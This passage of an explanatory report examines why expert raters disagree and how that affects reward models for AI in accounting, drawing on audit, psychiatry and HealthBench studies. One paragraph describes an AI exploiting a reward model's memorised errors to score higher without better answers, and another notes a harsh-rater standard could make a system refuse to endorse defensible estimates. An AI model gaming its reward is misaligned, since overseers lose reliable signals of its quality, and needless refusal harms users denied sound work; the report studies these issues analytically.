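times as many comparisons. With 72% agreement, the error rate is 17% and the developer needs 2.3 times as many. The experts' 71% in *GDPval* gives 2.4. At 60% agreement the factor is 5, and at 55% it is 10.

The same arithmetic shows how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose three experts judge the same pair and the majority decides. At 72% agreement, the majority is wrong 7.5% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.72 of an error-free comparison. If each expert judges a different pair instead, each pair is worth 0.44, for a total of 1.32. New pairs therefore provide almost twice as much information, as long as they are cheap to produce. Repeated ratings make more sense for a test set, where a developer may care about each verdict.

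The assumption of equal error rates is the weakest one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Suppose half the pairs are hard, and experts agree on 94% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones. Overall agreement is again 72%, but the factor of 2.3 is wrong for both halves. The developer needs only 1.1 times as many easy pairs, and the model would learn nothing from any number of hard ones. If the hard pairs are the ones that need an accountant's expertise, more data will mostly improve the model on pairs a layperson could have judged.

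Experiments with artificial noise broadly support the idea that reward models can tolerate random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers made 33.6% of 300,000 labels wrong, and performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels. They suspect that with noisy labels, the trend needs more comparisons to emerge clearly. The formula above would imply about nine times as many comparisons if errors were equally likely on all pairs, but the researchers made errors more likely on close pairs.

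*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested reward models on a public set of human preferences by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when 16% of pairs were swapped for one small model, DeBERTa, and 33% for another, Gemma-2-2B. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking gap.

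*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with arbitrary ones, and accuracy on a standard test of reward models dropped from 84% to 76%. Accuracy fell little on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. Accounting questions probably resemble the reasoning category, so developers in technical fields have more reason to pay for careful labels. All three experiments used deliberately random errors, so they don't show what happens when experts tend to err in the same direction.

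### Statistical models that outperform their experts

If inconsistency is the main problem, a formula that applies an expert's own weights without slips should be more accurate than the expert. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s. They use a framework called the lens model, after Egon Brunswik's idea that people see an outcome only through cues, as if through a lens. In one study, 43 bank loan officers saw five cues about each of 60 large corporations and predicted which would go bankrupt. Researchers can fit one weighted sum of the cues to the officers' predictions and another to the actual bankruptcies. The lens model equation connects the two:

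r_a = G × R_s × R_e + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

- r_a is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between ratings and outcomes.
- R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the expert's ratings.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, which is high if the expert weights the cues appropriately.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It reflects valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of cues.

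Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 31 studies with 1,055 participants, some of them students, and found averages of 0.63 for G, 0.77 for R_s and 0.73 for R_e. Earlier research put C at about 0.08. With these values, the first term of the equation is 0.354 and the second is 0.035, which gives an accuracy of 0.39. The average accuracy they measured was also 0.39, although the equation need not hold exactly for averages.

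A formula that replaces the expert always follows its own weights, so R_s becomes 1. The formula also loses whatever C contributed, which leaves G × R_e = 0.63 × 0.73 = 0.46. It gains 0.106 from perfect consistency and loses the 0.035 that came from the expert's special knowledge, for a net gain of 0.07. This is why a crude copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. But R_s also falls when an expert combines cues by a more complicated rule, not only when the expert is inconsistent. If that rule is valid, C will be higher and the formula may be less accurate than the expert.

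| Field | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of formulas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Education | 0.39 | 0.51 | +0.12 |
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.26 | +0.04 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.60 | +0.16 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.46 | +0.07 |

The formulas did slightly worse in business, the field closest to accounting. The tasks included predicting loan repayments, share prices and advertising sales at *Time* magazine. Experts' accuracy ranged from 0.12 for analysts predicting returns on securities to 0.75 for the *Time* staff.

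After correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, Kaufmann and colleagues report much larger advantages for formulas, of 0.23 overall and 0.02 in business. But they compare corrected figures for the formulas with uncorrected figures for people. When both are corrected, the formulas' advantage is 0.17 overall, and people are again ahead in business, by 0.03.

In a follow-up, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) calculated the difference for each of 52 tasks and then averaged the differences, which is more direct than multiplying averages. They count 42 tasks on which the formula did better, although the results they list show 35 above zero, six at zero and 11 below. The average advantage was again 0.07, but it was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts. In business it was 0.02, with a margin of error that easily includes zero.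 So a model of an expert does beat the expert on average, but the advantage is small for professionals, and in business the two are about even. Even then, the formula is useful to a developer because applying it to another case takes almost no effort.

### Reward models as models of experts

A reward model resembles these formulas because it is fitted to people's judgments, is used in their place, and gives the same answer the same score every time. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is very similar to them. It is a weighted sum of 12 features, such as whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and the researchers estimated the weights from people's choices, much as in policy capturing. It predicted the clear preferences of people it had not seen in training 72.8% of the time, about as often as people repeated their own clear preferences (74%).

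A model could in principle do even better. If people's choices depart from their own standard at random, 74% self-agreement implies that they err about 15% of the time, so a model that captured the standard perfectly would match about 85% of their choices.

Some evidence suggests that reward models can correct raters' mistakes. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the human labels that a reward model contradicted in two public datasets, 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Language models trained on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, so the reward model had apparently fixed more mistakes than it introduced.

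With professionals, the results are less encouraging. The *GDPval* grading model agreed with its experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. If the experts' disagreements were all random error, each expert would be right 82% of the time, and a perfect model of their shared standard would match them equally often. On that assumption, the 66% agreement implies that the model was right about 75% of the time, less often than a single expert. Either the model had not learned the standard well or the experts did not share one.

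There are also reasons to expect less from reward models than from the formulas. A loan officer's formula contains only cues a researcher judged relevant, whereas a reward model processes the whole answer and can pick up any feature that correlates with the experts' choices. *Aligning to Illusions* found that a model trained on pure noise ranked answers by length. Researchers also tested the formulas against real outcomes such as bankruptcies, while developers usually test reward models against more ratings. That test won't reveal systematic errors in the ratings.

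The most serious difference is that training an AI against a reward model is in effect a search for the answers that the model scores highest, whereas companies don't rewrite their accounts thousands of times to suit a loan officer's formula. The AI will tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, so random errors no longer cancel out. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes how reward models can memorize errors in noisy data, which the AI then exploits to score higher without giving better answers.

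### Second opinions in auditing

A simpler remedy is to have an auditor make the same judgment twice and average the two, which psychologists call drawing on the crowd within. Zimbelman (2022), in *Can Auditors Improve Their Judgment by Drawing on the Crowd Within?*, found that this brought auditors' judgments closer to those of an expert panel. When auditors made the first judgment quickly and intuitively, their judgments became easier to justify. Zimbelman concludes that auditors gain relevant knowledge as they develop expertise but don't seem to use it better without such help. This fits the idea that professionals know more than they express in any single rating. But the benchmark was other experts' opinion, so the experiment doesn't show that the averages were closer to the truth.

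A second judgment from the same person reduces random error but not personal leanings, while a second person's judgment reduces both. Based on Ashton's 1974 figures, a single rating would correlate at 0.84 with the auditors' shared standard, the average of two ratings by one auditor at 0.88, and the average of ratings by two auditors at 0.91. A second rating from the same auditor therefore provides about 60% of the benefit of a rating from another auditor. This makes repeat ratings useful when experts are scarce, provided that the experts wait long enough to forget their first answer.

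Audit firms rely more often on discussion and review, where a manager checks a junior colleague's work, than on averaging. Trotman, Yetton and Zimmer (1983), in *Individual and Group Judgments of Internal Control-Systems*, studied groups as well as individuals. Unlike averaging, working together makes the judgments dependent on each other. A manager inclined to give a 5 may settle on 7 or 8 after seeing a colleague's 7, and the review then removes little of the original error. If the manager gave both opinions equal weight, the result would be their average.

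But discussion can also correct a rater's oversight, which averaging can't. Suppose one auditor notices that a clerk's initials are missing and rates a control 2, and another misses this and rates it 8. The average is 5, which is wrong whether or not the missing initials matter. If the two auditors talk, the second can look at the document and change the rating to 2. The senior auditor who settled disagreements for *FinancialAuditBench* could do the same. So averaging seems better suited to small differences in how raters weigh the same facts, and discussion to cases where one of them has missed a fact.

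## The view that experts disagree because they hold different standards

Some researchers think much expert disagreement arises because competent professionals follow different but defensible standards, so their ratings differ even when everyone is careful. For example, two auditors may both notice that a clerk's initials are missing but disagree about how much it matters. If neither has made a mistake, averaging their ratings won't correct anything.

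International accounting standards let a company report investment property either at cost less depreciation or at its current fair value, so two good accountants can report different figures for the same building. If one method gives $2 million and the other $3 million, the average of $2.5 million is wrong under both. An averaged rating may likewise match no expert's judgment.

For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed experts who rate AI output for a living, and argues that training on human feedback depends on reviewers agreeing on one solution. This works where a question has one right answer, but not in fields that rely on debate. Accounting has both kinds of question. A bank reconciliation either balances or doesn't, but accountants can reasonably disagree about how many of a bank's loans will go bad.

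### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users. The messages covered ten risks, such as a chatbot supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, at three levels of severity and three of directness. For example, one user with a drinking problem hints at an "elaborate" after-work routine, while another says outright that the hangovers are ruining their work. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered every message, for a total of 360 answers.

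Three certified psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. They then rated the answers independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
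|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
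| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

No factor reached an ICC of 0.40 for a single rater, and anything below that is poor by the guideline Jafari and colleagues use. Adding psychiatrists would raise the ICC of the averaged ratings, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, but the average still wouldn't represent any one psychiatrist's opinion.

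The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to users with hallucinations, where their scores were on average 0.602 points from the mean of the three, and to users with suicidal thoughts (0.598). They disagreed least about ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues find it troubling that experts differ most where a bad answer could do the most damage. The difference in disagreement between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is probably real but small, at 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

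The raters agreed least on "boundaries", which concerns how clearly an answer explains a chatbot's limits and tells the user when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. In an interview afterwards, C described giving a high grade only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When A gave a 4 and C gave a 2, the average was 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive answer, a description that neither psychiatrist had given.

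The interviews revealed three general outlooks. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and tolerated answers that were merely unhelpful. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold answer a failure. C emphasized culture and circumstances, and thought a chatbot should be explicit about its limits because it can't know how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to.

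Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more calibration wouldn't resolve it. They argue that if the psychiatrists talked longer and converged, the ratings might only measure conformity.

### How much of this disagreement was about standards

The study had only three raters, and Jafari and colleagues chose them to differ in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat. It can therefore show that differences in outlook exist, which is all the team claims in its more careful passages, but not how common they are. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, the study also can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have come up with a coherent philosophy to explain scores they had given for other reasons.

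Nobody rated an answer twice, either, so the study, unlike Ashton's, can't separate lasting disagreement from random error.

The statistics also count differences in leniency as disagreement. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists' average scores have a variance of 0.82. Each psychiatrist's own scores varied much less, with a variance of perhaps 0.4, judging by the published averages and score counts. The total is 1.22, and an ICC of 0.087 means real differences between answers account for 0.087 × 1.22 = 0.106 of it. If we ignore leniency and divide by 0.4 instead, the ICC is about 0.27, which is three times as high but still poor. On active listening, the three averages were close together, so leniency can't explain much of the low ICC there.

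Differences in leniency also account for the study's most striking number, a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 on boundaries. Three raters who ignored the answers and always gave their own fixed score, say 4, 3 and 2, would get an alpha of about −0.5. The negative value therefore need not mean, as Jafari and colleagues conclude, that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, others systematically scored it low. The team also points out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A had rated 4. This is very weak evidence that C disliked what A liked, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

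The material also made agreement harder. All four models were reasonably capable and the messages were invented, so the set had few terrible answers that everyone would have marked down. Average scores for harm were mostly above 4. Raters tend to agree less when answers are this similar, and the lack of extreme cases probably lowered agreement in Reckers and Taylor's auditing experiment too.

Part of the dispute over boundaries may come from the wording of the rubric. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a therapist fits neither description. C may have followed the first half of the definition of a 2, and A the second half of the definition of a 4. If the psychiatrists had been asked separately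 whether the answer identified the chatbot as an AI, they would probably have agreed, though they might still have disagreed about whether it should have.

The harm scores don't fit Jafari and colleagues' account of C's outlook very well. They say C saw the answers as more dangerous than the other raters did, because C gave the highest harm scores, but a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the answers the safest. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, so B seems to have scored a general impression of each answer more than two separate qualities.

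The 1.69-point gap on boundaries remains. It is far too large and consistent across 360 answers to be random error, and C's scores match the criterion that C described. The weak agreement on the other factors also remains, but the study can't show how much of it reflects different standards. The claim that calibration couldn't help is the weakest, since the team tried only one session and one rubric.

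Other clinicians have agreed quite well about suicide risk. *VERA-MH* tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In its validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), mental health clinicians independently rated conversations on five aspects of safety. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 after calibration. The test's developers narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow, which they say helped AI judges reach similar agreement with clinicians. So clinicians can agree about suicide risk, at least when they answer narrow questions. But narrow questions can leave out the disputed part, such as whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI.

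A much larger dataset gives the view mixed support. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in these judgments, a variance of 0.0043. A typical physician's pass rate was therefore about 7 percentage points above or below the average of 77%.

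Overall strictness contributed little to disagreement in the same data. Two physicians graded the same item differently about 22% of the time. For yes/no labels, this implies a variance of 0.22 / 2 = 0.11 between physicians who graded the same item. Overall strictness accounts for 0.0043 of that, or 4%. Differences like the one between A and C are apparently rare when many physicians apply specific criteria.

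Physicians' standards could still differ in ways this calculation misses. A physician who is strict about hedging but lenient about emergency referrals would look average overall. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains to case-by-case differences in judgment and momentary inconsistency. But that share must also include real differences between good and bad answers, so it does not measure disagreement.

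They also tested whether disagreement depended on the kind of uncertainty in the question. Other physicians had tagged some of the questions as missing context or ambiguously worded, and others as involving real medical uncertainty. If experts disagree because medicine allows several defensible answers, they should disagree most where there is real medical uncertainty. But medical uncertainty had no effect (an odds ratio of 1.01), while missing context and ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement two and a half times. A physician who has to guess the patient's age may guess differently from a colleague with identical standards. These problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however, so most of it remains unexplained.

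In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. They traced most disagreements to underspecified tasks or response style. That counts against treating the disagreements as simple noise, but only those over style are differences in standards, and clearer tasks might remove the ones caused by underspecification.

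### What a reward model learns from two camps

Different standards matter for training because a reward model can't distinguish them from individual uncertainty. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists always prefer an answer that begins with a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, and 40% always prefer the same answer without it. The model fits this as a mild preference, scoring the answer with the reminder ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. It would learn the same difference if every psychiatrist were slightly unsure and chose the reminder 60% of the time.

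The trained chatbot can include the reminder in far more than 60% of its answers, however. Developers reward the AI for high scores and usually penalize it for drifting from its original behavior. If both answers were equally likely before training, the best trade-off makes the one with the reminder e^(0.41/β) times as likely as the other, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the chatbot would include the reminder 98% of the time. That is reasonable if every expert leans slightly toward the reminder, but if the experts hold different standards, 40% of them get a chatbot they consider wrong.

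Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no amount of anonymous either/or data can distinguish these situations. Repeated ratings by the same person can. This table shows three groups of raters who all choose the first answer 60% of the time:

| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose the first answer, 40% always the second | 48% | 0% |
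| Everyone chooses the first answer 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose the first, 80% have no preference and flip a coin | 48% | 40% |

The difference between the two columns, which measures lasting disagreement, is 48 points for the camps, zero for the unsure raters and 8 points for the last group. To find out how many choices are coin flips, a developer has to let raters answer "no preference". The proof assumes that the two ratings are independent apart from the rater's lasting views, so raters who remember their first choice will seem more divided into camps than they are. The researchers tested their method only on simulated data.

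The outcome can be stranger with more than two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if developers compare all pairs equally often, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule also used in elections. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

Imagine that answer A reminds the user that it is an AI, B only recommends professional help, and C offers vague sympathy. Sixty percent of psychiatrists rank them A, B, C. The other 40% think the reminder drives people away, and rank them B, C, A. The scores are:

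- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

B wins even though most psychiatrists prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine which camp the AI follows. The majority could also manipulate the result by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's score to 0.4 and make A win.

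Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If mentioning the grants lowers satisfaction by one point for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by ten for each of the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points. But answers that mention the grants lose four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to DPO, a popular method that needs no separate reward model.

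Under the theory, the error view is right when people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average satisfaction. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people much more than others, as an AI reminder might.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction when users differ. In the worst case, standard methods do about twice as badly as the best possible method, even without a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty, the shortfall can grow exponentially as people choose more decisively, or even have no limit, depending on which pairs of responses the developer selects for comparison. These worst cases are weak evidence about a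 typical accounting dataset, but they show that more data alone does not prevent the shortfall.

### Proposals that preserve disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the information lost when experts' differing ratings are reduced to a single label, but each still requires someone to choose which standard the system follows.

The most thorough proposal is to keep every expert's judgment and the reasons for it. In *The Judgment Paradox*, Phan (2026) would have about five experts rate each item, state their main reason and confidence, and then review each other's judgments anonymously. They would have to explain their agreement as well as their disagreement, since two experts may prefer the same answer for unrelated reasons. A developer could later distinguish disagreements over whether accuracy or safety matters more from those with no clear basis. But having five experts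 review each other adds 20 reviews per item, and nobody has tested whether the extra information improves an AI. Phan would train mainly on example answers that convey the uncertainty, so someone would have to decide how much space each side gets.

Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they rate anything, then storing the ratings separately for each outlook. A crisis hotline could train its system on the ratings of clinicians whose approach suits a crisis. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't do this so easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues would still average ratings for qualities on which experts agree adequately, and would send the most disputed kinds of answer to a human.

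A separate model of each rater would preserve even more detail, but each model would need enough informative ratings. A model of psychiatrist C's view of boundaries would have only 28 scores other than 2 to learn from.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range, and judged each answer by the bottom of it, did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging answers by the bottom of the range is also a choice of standard, because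 it gives the harshest raters something close to a veto. That seems right for dangerous requests, but in accounting it might produce a system that refuses to endorse any estimate that one strict reviewer would object to.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, November 2026) applies the idea of a range to professional estimates. It proposes a protocol in which an accountant records an estimate before seeing the AI's, receives the AI's answer with a source for each claim, checks it, and signs a written conclusion. The researchers had an accountant and an audit manager sort 20 invented cases by stage of work and by whether they required looking things up or judgment. The two agreed on the stage in all 20 cases and on the type of work in 18. That is good agreement about which tasks need judgment, but the researchers didn't test whether the two would reach the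 same judgments.

To test whether the protocol improves accountants' conclusions, the team needs a standard to score them against. It proposes having a panel of five independent experts rate at least 12 statements about the evidence, assumptions and reasoning in each case. If alpha fell below 0.80, or the experts couldn't agree on what counts as defensible, the team would revise the material and have them rate it again independently. The team would drop any case on which the experts still disagreed. Huang and colleagues warn against using discussion to reach an artificial consensus that hides a real range of defensible interpretations.

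The experts would also state the lowest and highest defensible figures, L and U. An accountant's estimate x would then get an error score of

max(L − x, 0, x − U) / s

where s is a scale that the team sets from a pilot study. If the experts would accept a loan-loss allowance between $10 million and $14 million, estimates of $11 million and $13 million both have an error of zero, and $15 million is $1 million out. The team decided against simply measuring the distance from the midpoint, because that would assume that $12 million is better than every other defensible figure.

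The team hasn't recruited a panel, so nobody knows how many cases would remain. Removing those on which the experts can't agree makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes the ones where standards conflict most, and a system that does well on the rest could still fail on them. The rule does keep cases where experts favor different figures but can still agree on the range. A range is easier to use for testing than for training. A test can accept any figure between $10 million and $14 million, but a company's accounts need a single number, and someone has to decide which one the AI should give.

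## How the design of the rating task changes agreement

Accountants given the same facts may disagree on a loan-loss allowance but still agree on the range it should fall in. Developers therefore can't expect a single level of agreement from accountants or analysts. Agreement can be nearly unanimous or barely better than chance, depending on how much of the judgment the question leaves to the rater.

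### From rating controls to planning work

When auditors rated payroll controls in Ashton's 1974 experiment, the average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70. In *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning* (1976), Joyce asked 35 auditors to take the next step and plan the audit work. They read cases about accounts receivable, the money customers owe a company, and wrote down how many hours they would spend on each of five audit procedures. Joyce totaled the hours for each case and correlated the auditors' totals.

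Buckless reports that the correlation between pairs of auditors averaged only 0.37 and ranged from −0.69 to 0.94. Some pairs planned almost the same pattern of work, while in the worst pair, one auditor tended to add hours where the other cut them. At a correlation of 0.37, two auditors would rank two random cases in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 75% at 0.70.

An auditor planning hours has to decide how strong the controls are and then how much that should change the work, which creates more chances to disagree. Separation of duties explained 28.1% of the variation in Joyce's planned hours, compared with 51.4% of the variation in Ashton's ratings. Kerr (1989), in *Information Integration in Audit Planning*, adds that Joyce's auditors had to consider two broader checks on the figures as well as the controls.

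Kerr describes a 1986 experiment by Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi in which auditors planned the extent and timing of detailed tests. Their consensus was 0.58 when they received reliability ratings for the separate components of a control system, and 0.94 when they received one rating for the whole system. Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi concluded that auditors disagree about how to combine evidence on the components into an overall view.

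The 0.94 correlation probably exaggerates how similar the plans were. If each case has only one rating, the plans of any two auditors who add work for weaker controls will correlate highly. Even if one auditor adds 10 hours for each step down the scale and the other adds 100, their plans will correlate perfectly.

This may also explain why two accounts of *Auditor Consensus in Internal Control Evaluation and Audit Program-Planning* (Gaumnitz, Nunamaker and colleagues, 1982) conflict. Kerr reports an average consensus among its auditors of 0.62, far above Joyce's, while Morton and Felix cite the paper as evidence that planning decisions vary greatly. The accounts can both be right if the auditors ranked the cases similarly but planned very different amounts of work.

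Kerr thinks the results of these studies differ because people agree less on tasks that take more expertise, especially if they have less experience than the job normally requires. That fits the fall in agreement from 0.94 to 0.58 to 0.37. But the 0.37 comes from a different study with different cases, and the 0.62 in Gaumnitz and colleagues suggests that agreement on planning work can be higher than Joyce found.

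### Narrower questions

Experts also seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In a 1985 study by Strawser, 48 auditors from local and regional firms judged the risk of missing a serious error in a payroll account as a whole, and their consensus was 0.45. In the accounts payable study from the same year, Libby, Artman and Willingham asked only about the controls over one stream of transactions, and consensus was 0.68. However, their auditors all came from one large firm, which may have raised their agreement.

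Buckless tested the effect of breadth directly. His 61 auditors, mostly managers, came from six of the Big Eight firms. They all read the same eight cases about accounts receivable and rated the audit risk in each from 1 to 9. Thirty rated the risk for the whole account, and 31 rated it for a single audit objective, valuation, which concerns whether the account states the receivables at the right amount.

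Consensus among the auditors was 0.49 for the whole account and 0.63 for valuation. Thirty of the 435 pairs of auditors who rated the whole account had negative correlations, compared with five of the 465 pairs who rated valuation. Ratings were also closer together for valuation in all eight cases, so the narrower question reduced differences in how high the auditors rated the cases as well as in how they ranked them.

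Buckless's significance tests overstate the certainty of the result because they treat the pairs of auditors as independent, although each auditor belongs to about 30 pairs. The valuation group also agreed more in all five firms where he could make the comparison, which is better evidence. If breadth made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 32.

Buckless also used a version of the lens model equation to split the agreement into parts. With the narrower question, the correlation between two auditors' weighted sums of the cues rose from 0.60 to 0.75, while the fit between each auditor's ratings and their own weighted sum rose only from 0.88 to 0.92. Agreement is roughly the first figure times the square of the second, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from auditors weighting the cues more similarly, and the rest came from each auditor applying their own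 weights more consistently.

Auditors may have agreed more on the narrower question because it required less guessing, rather than because it gave them a common standard. Buckless had chosen facts about valuation for his cases because auditors had rated them the most important, so the group that judged the whole account had to guess about other matters, such as whether the company had recorded all its sales. Different guesses would lower agreement even among auditors with identical standards, much as missing context did among the physicians in HealthBench.

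An earlier round of the experiment gave more mixed results. Seventy-one auditors rated the importance of 44 facts and procedures, again for either the whole account or valuation alone. For signs that errors were likely, the average correlation was 0.15 for the account and 0.19 for valuation. For broader checks, it was 0.17 and 0.28. For detailed tests, it was 0.50 and 0.47, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in Haron's study, auditors agreed much more about cases than about the importance of each part of a case.

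### Structured techniques and official procedures

If asking a narrow question improves agreement, dividing a broad question into narrow ones might too. Riley tested this in 1987. Five auditors from a large firm compared risk factors in pairs, saying which mattered more, and Riley used their answers to build a method for assessing risk. Then 36 other auditors and 29 students assessed five cases. About half of the participants used the new method, and the rest used a more traditional one. The new method increased agreement and brought the students' assessments closer to the auditors'. However, if it applied the five auditors' weights to everyone's assessments, those shared weights would account for some of the agreement.

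Splitting a question into parts doesn't always help. In a 1984 study by Jiambalvo and Waller, 13 auditors decided how much risk they could accept in detailed tests. Some gave a single overall answer, while others first assessed three component risks. The two groups' final answers did not differ significantly, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. The auditors who assessed the components still combined them in their own way.

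There is little evidence that official procedures raised agreement. Morton and Felix compared the old and new US standards on control risk using 64 auditors from the Big Six firms, divided into eight groups of seven to nine. The final risk ratings varied less under the old standard in three of four comparisons and less under the new one in the fourth, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

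Many of the auditors also seem not to have followed the new procedure, which allowed a risk rating below the maximum of 5 only if evidence supported it. Two groups had no results from tests of the controls, so their ratings should have been close to 5, but they averaged 3.5 and 4.0. Either the auditors counted the background description as evidence, or they rated what they believed instead of what they could support. A developer who gives raters a page of instructions could easily have the same problem.

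The auditors varied even more in their next recommendation, which was how many customers to write to for confirmation of what they owed. In one group of eight auditors given the same case and procedure, the recommendations ranged from 25 to 125 customers.

Some firms nevertheless built their methods around consensus. Kinney (1986), in *Audit Technology and Preferences for Auditing Standards*, distinguishes "structured" firms, which used tools such as formal scoring sheets and wanted different auditors to reach the same opinion, from "unstructured" firms, which accepted reasonable variation. A 1981 study of auditor consensus by Mock and Turner helped persuade the management of Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. to adopt more structure. But Kinney studied how firms voted on auditing standards, so the paper doesn't show whether structure made their auditors agree. In Buckless's main experiment, auditors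 agreed with colleagues at their own firm hardly any better than with auditors elsewhere. Very effective firm manuals would probably have produced a larger difference.

### Valuation models graded against each other

Financial analysts often have to estimate numbers that nobody can look up, such as what a company's shares are worth. To do this, they build a valuation model, a spreadsheet that forecasts the company's finances and converts the forecast into a value per share. Benchmarks for AI-built valuation models often use one expert's model as the answer key. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well professionals would do if they were graded this way.

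One study used 137 financial models that practicing analysts had built for commercial work, covering 65 companies with two or three models each. For each pair of models of the same company, one served as the answer key and the other was graded against it. The study compared up to nine quantities per pair, and the score was the share that fell within a set tolerance. The tolerance was 5% for revenue, 10% for the share price and half a percentage point for the cost of capital, the yearly rate that analysts use to discount future cash.

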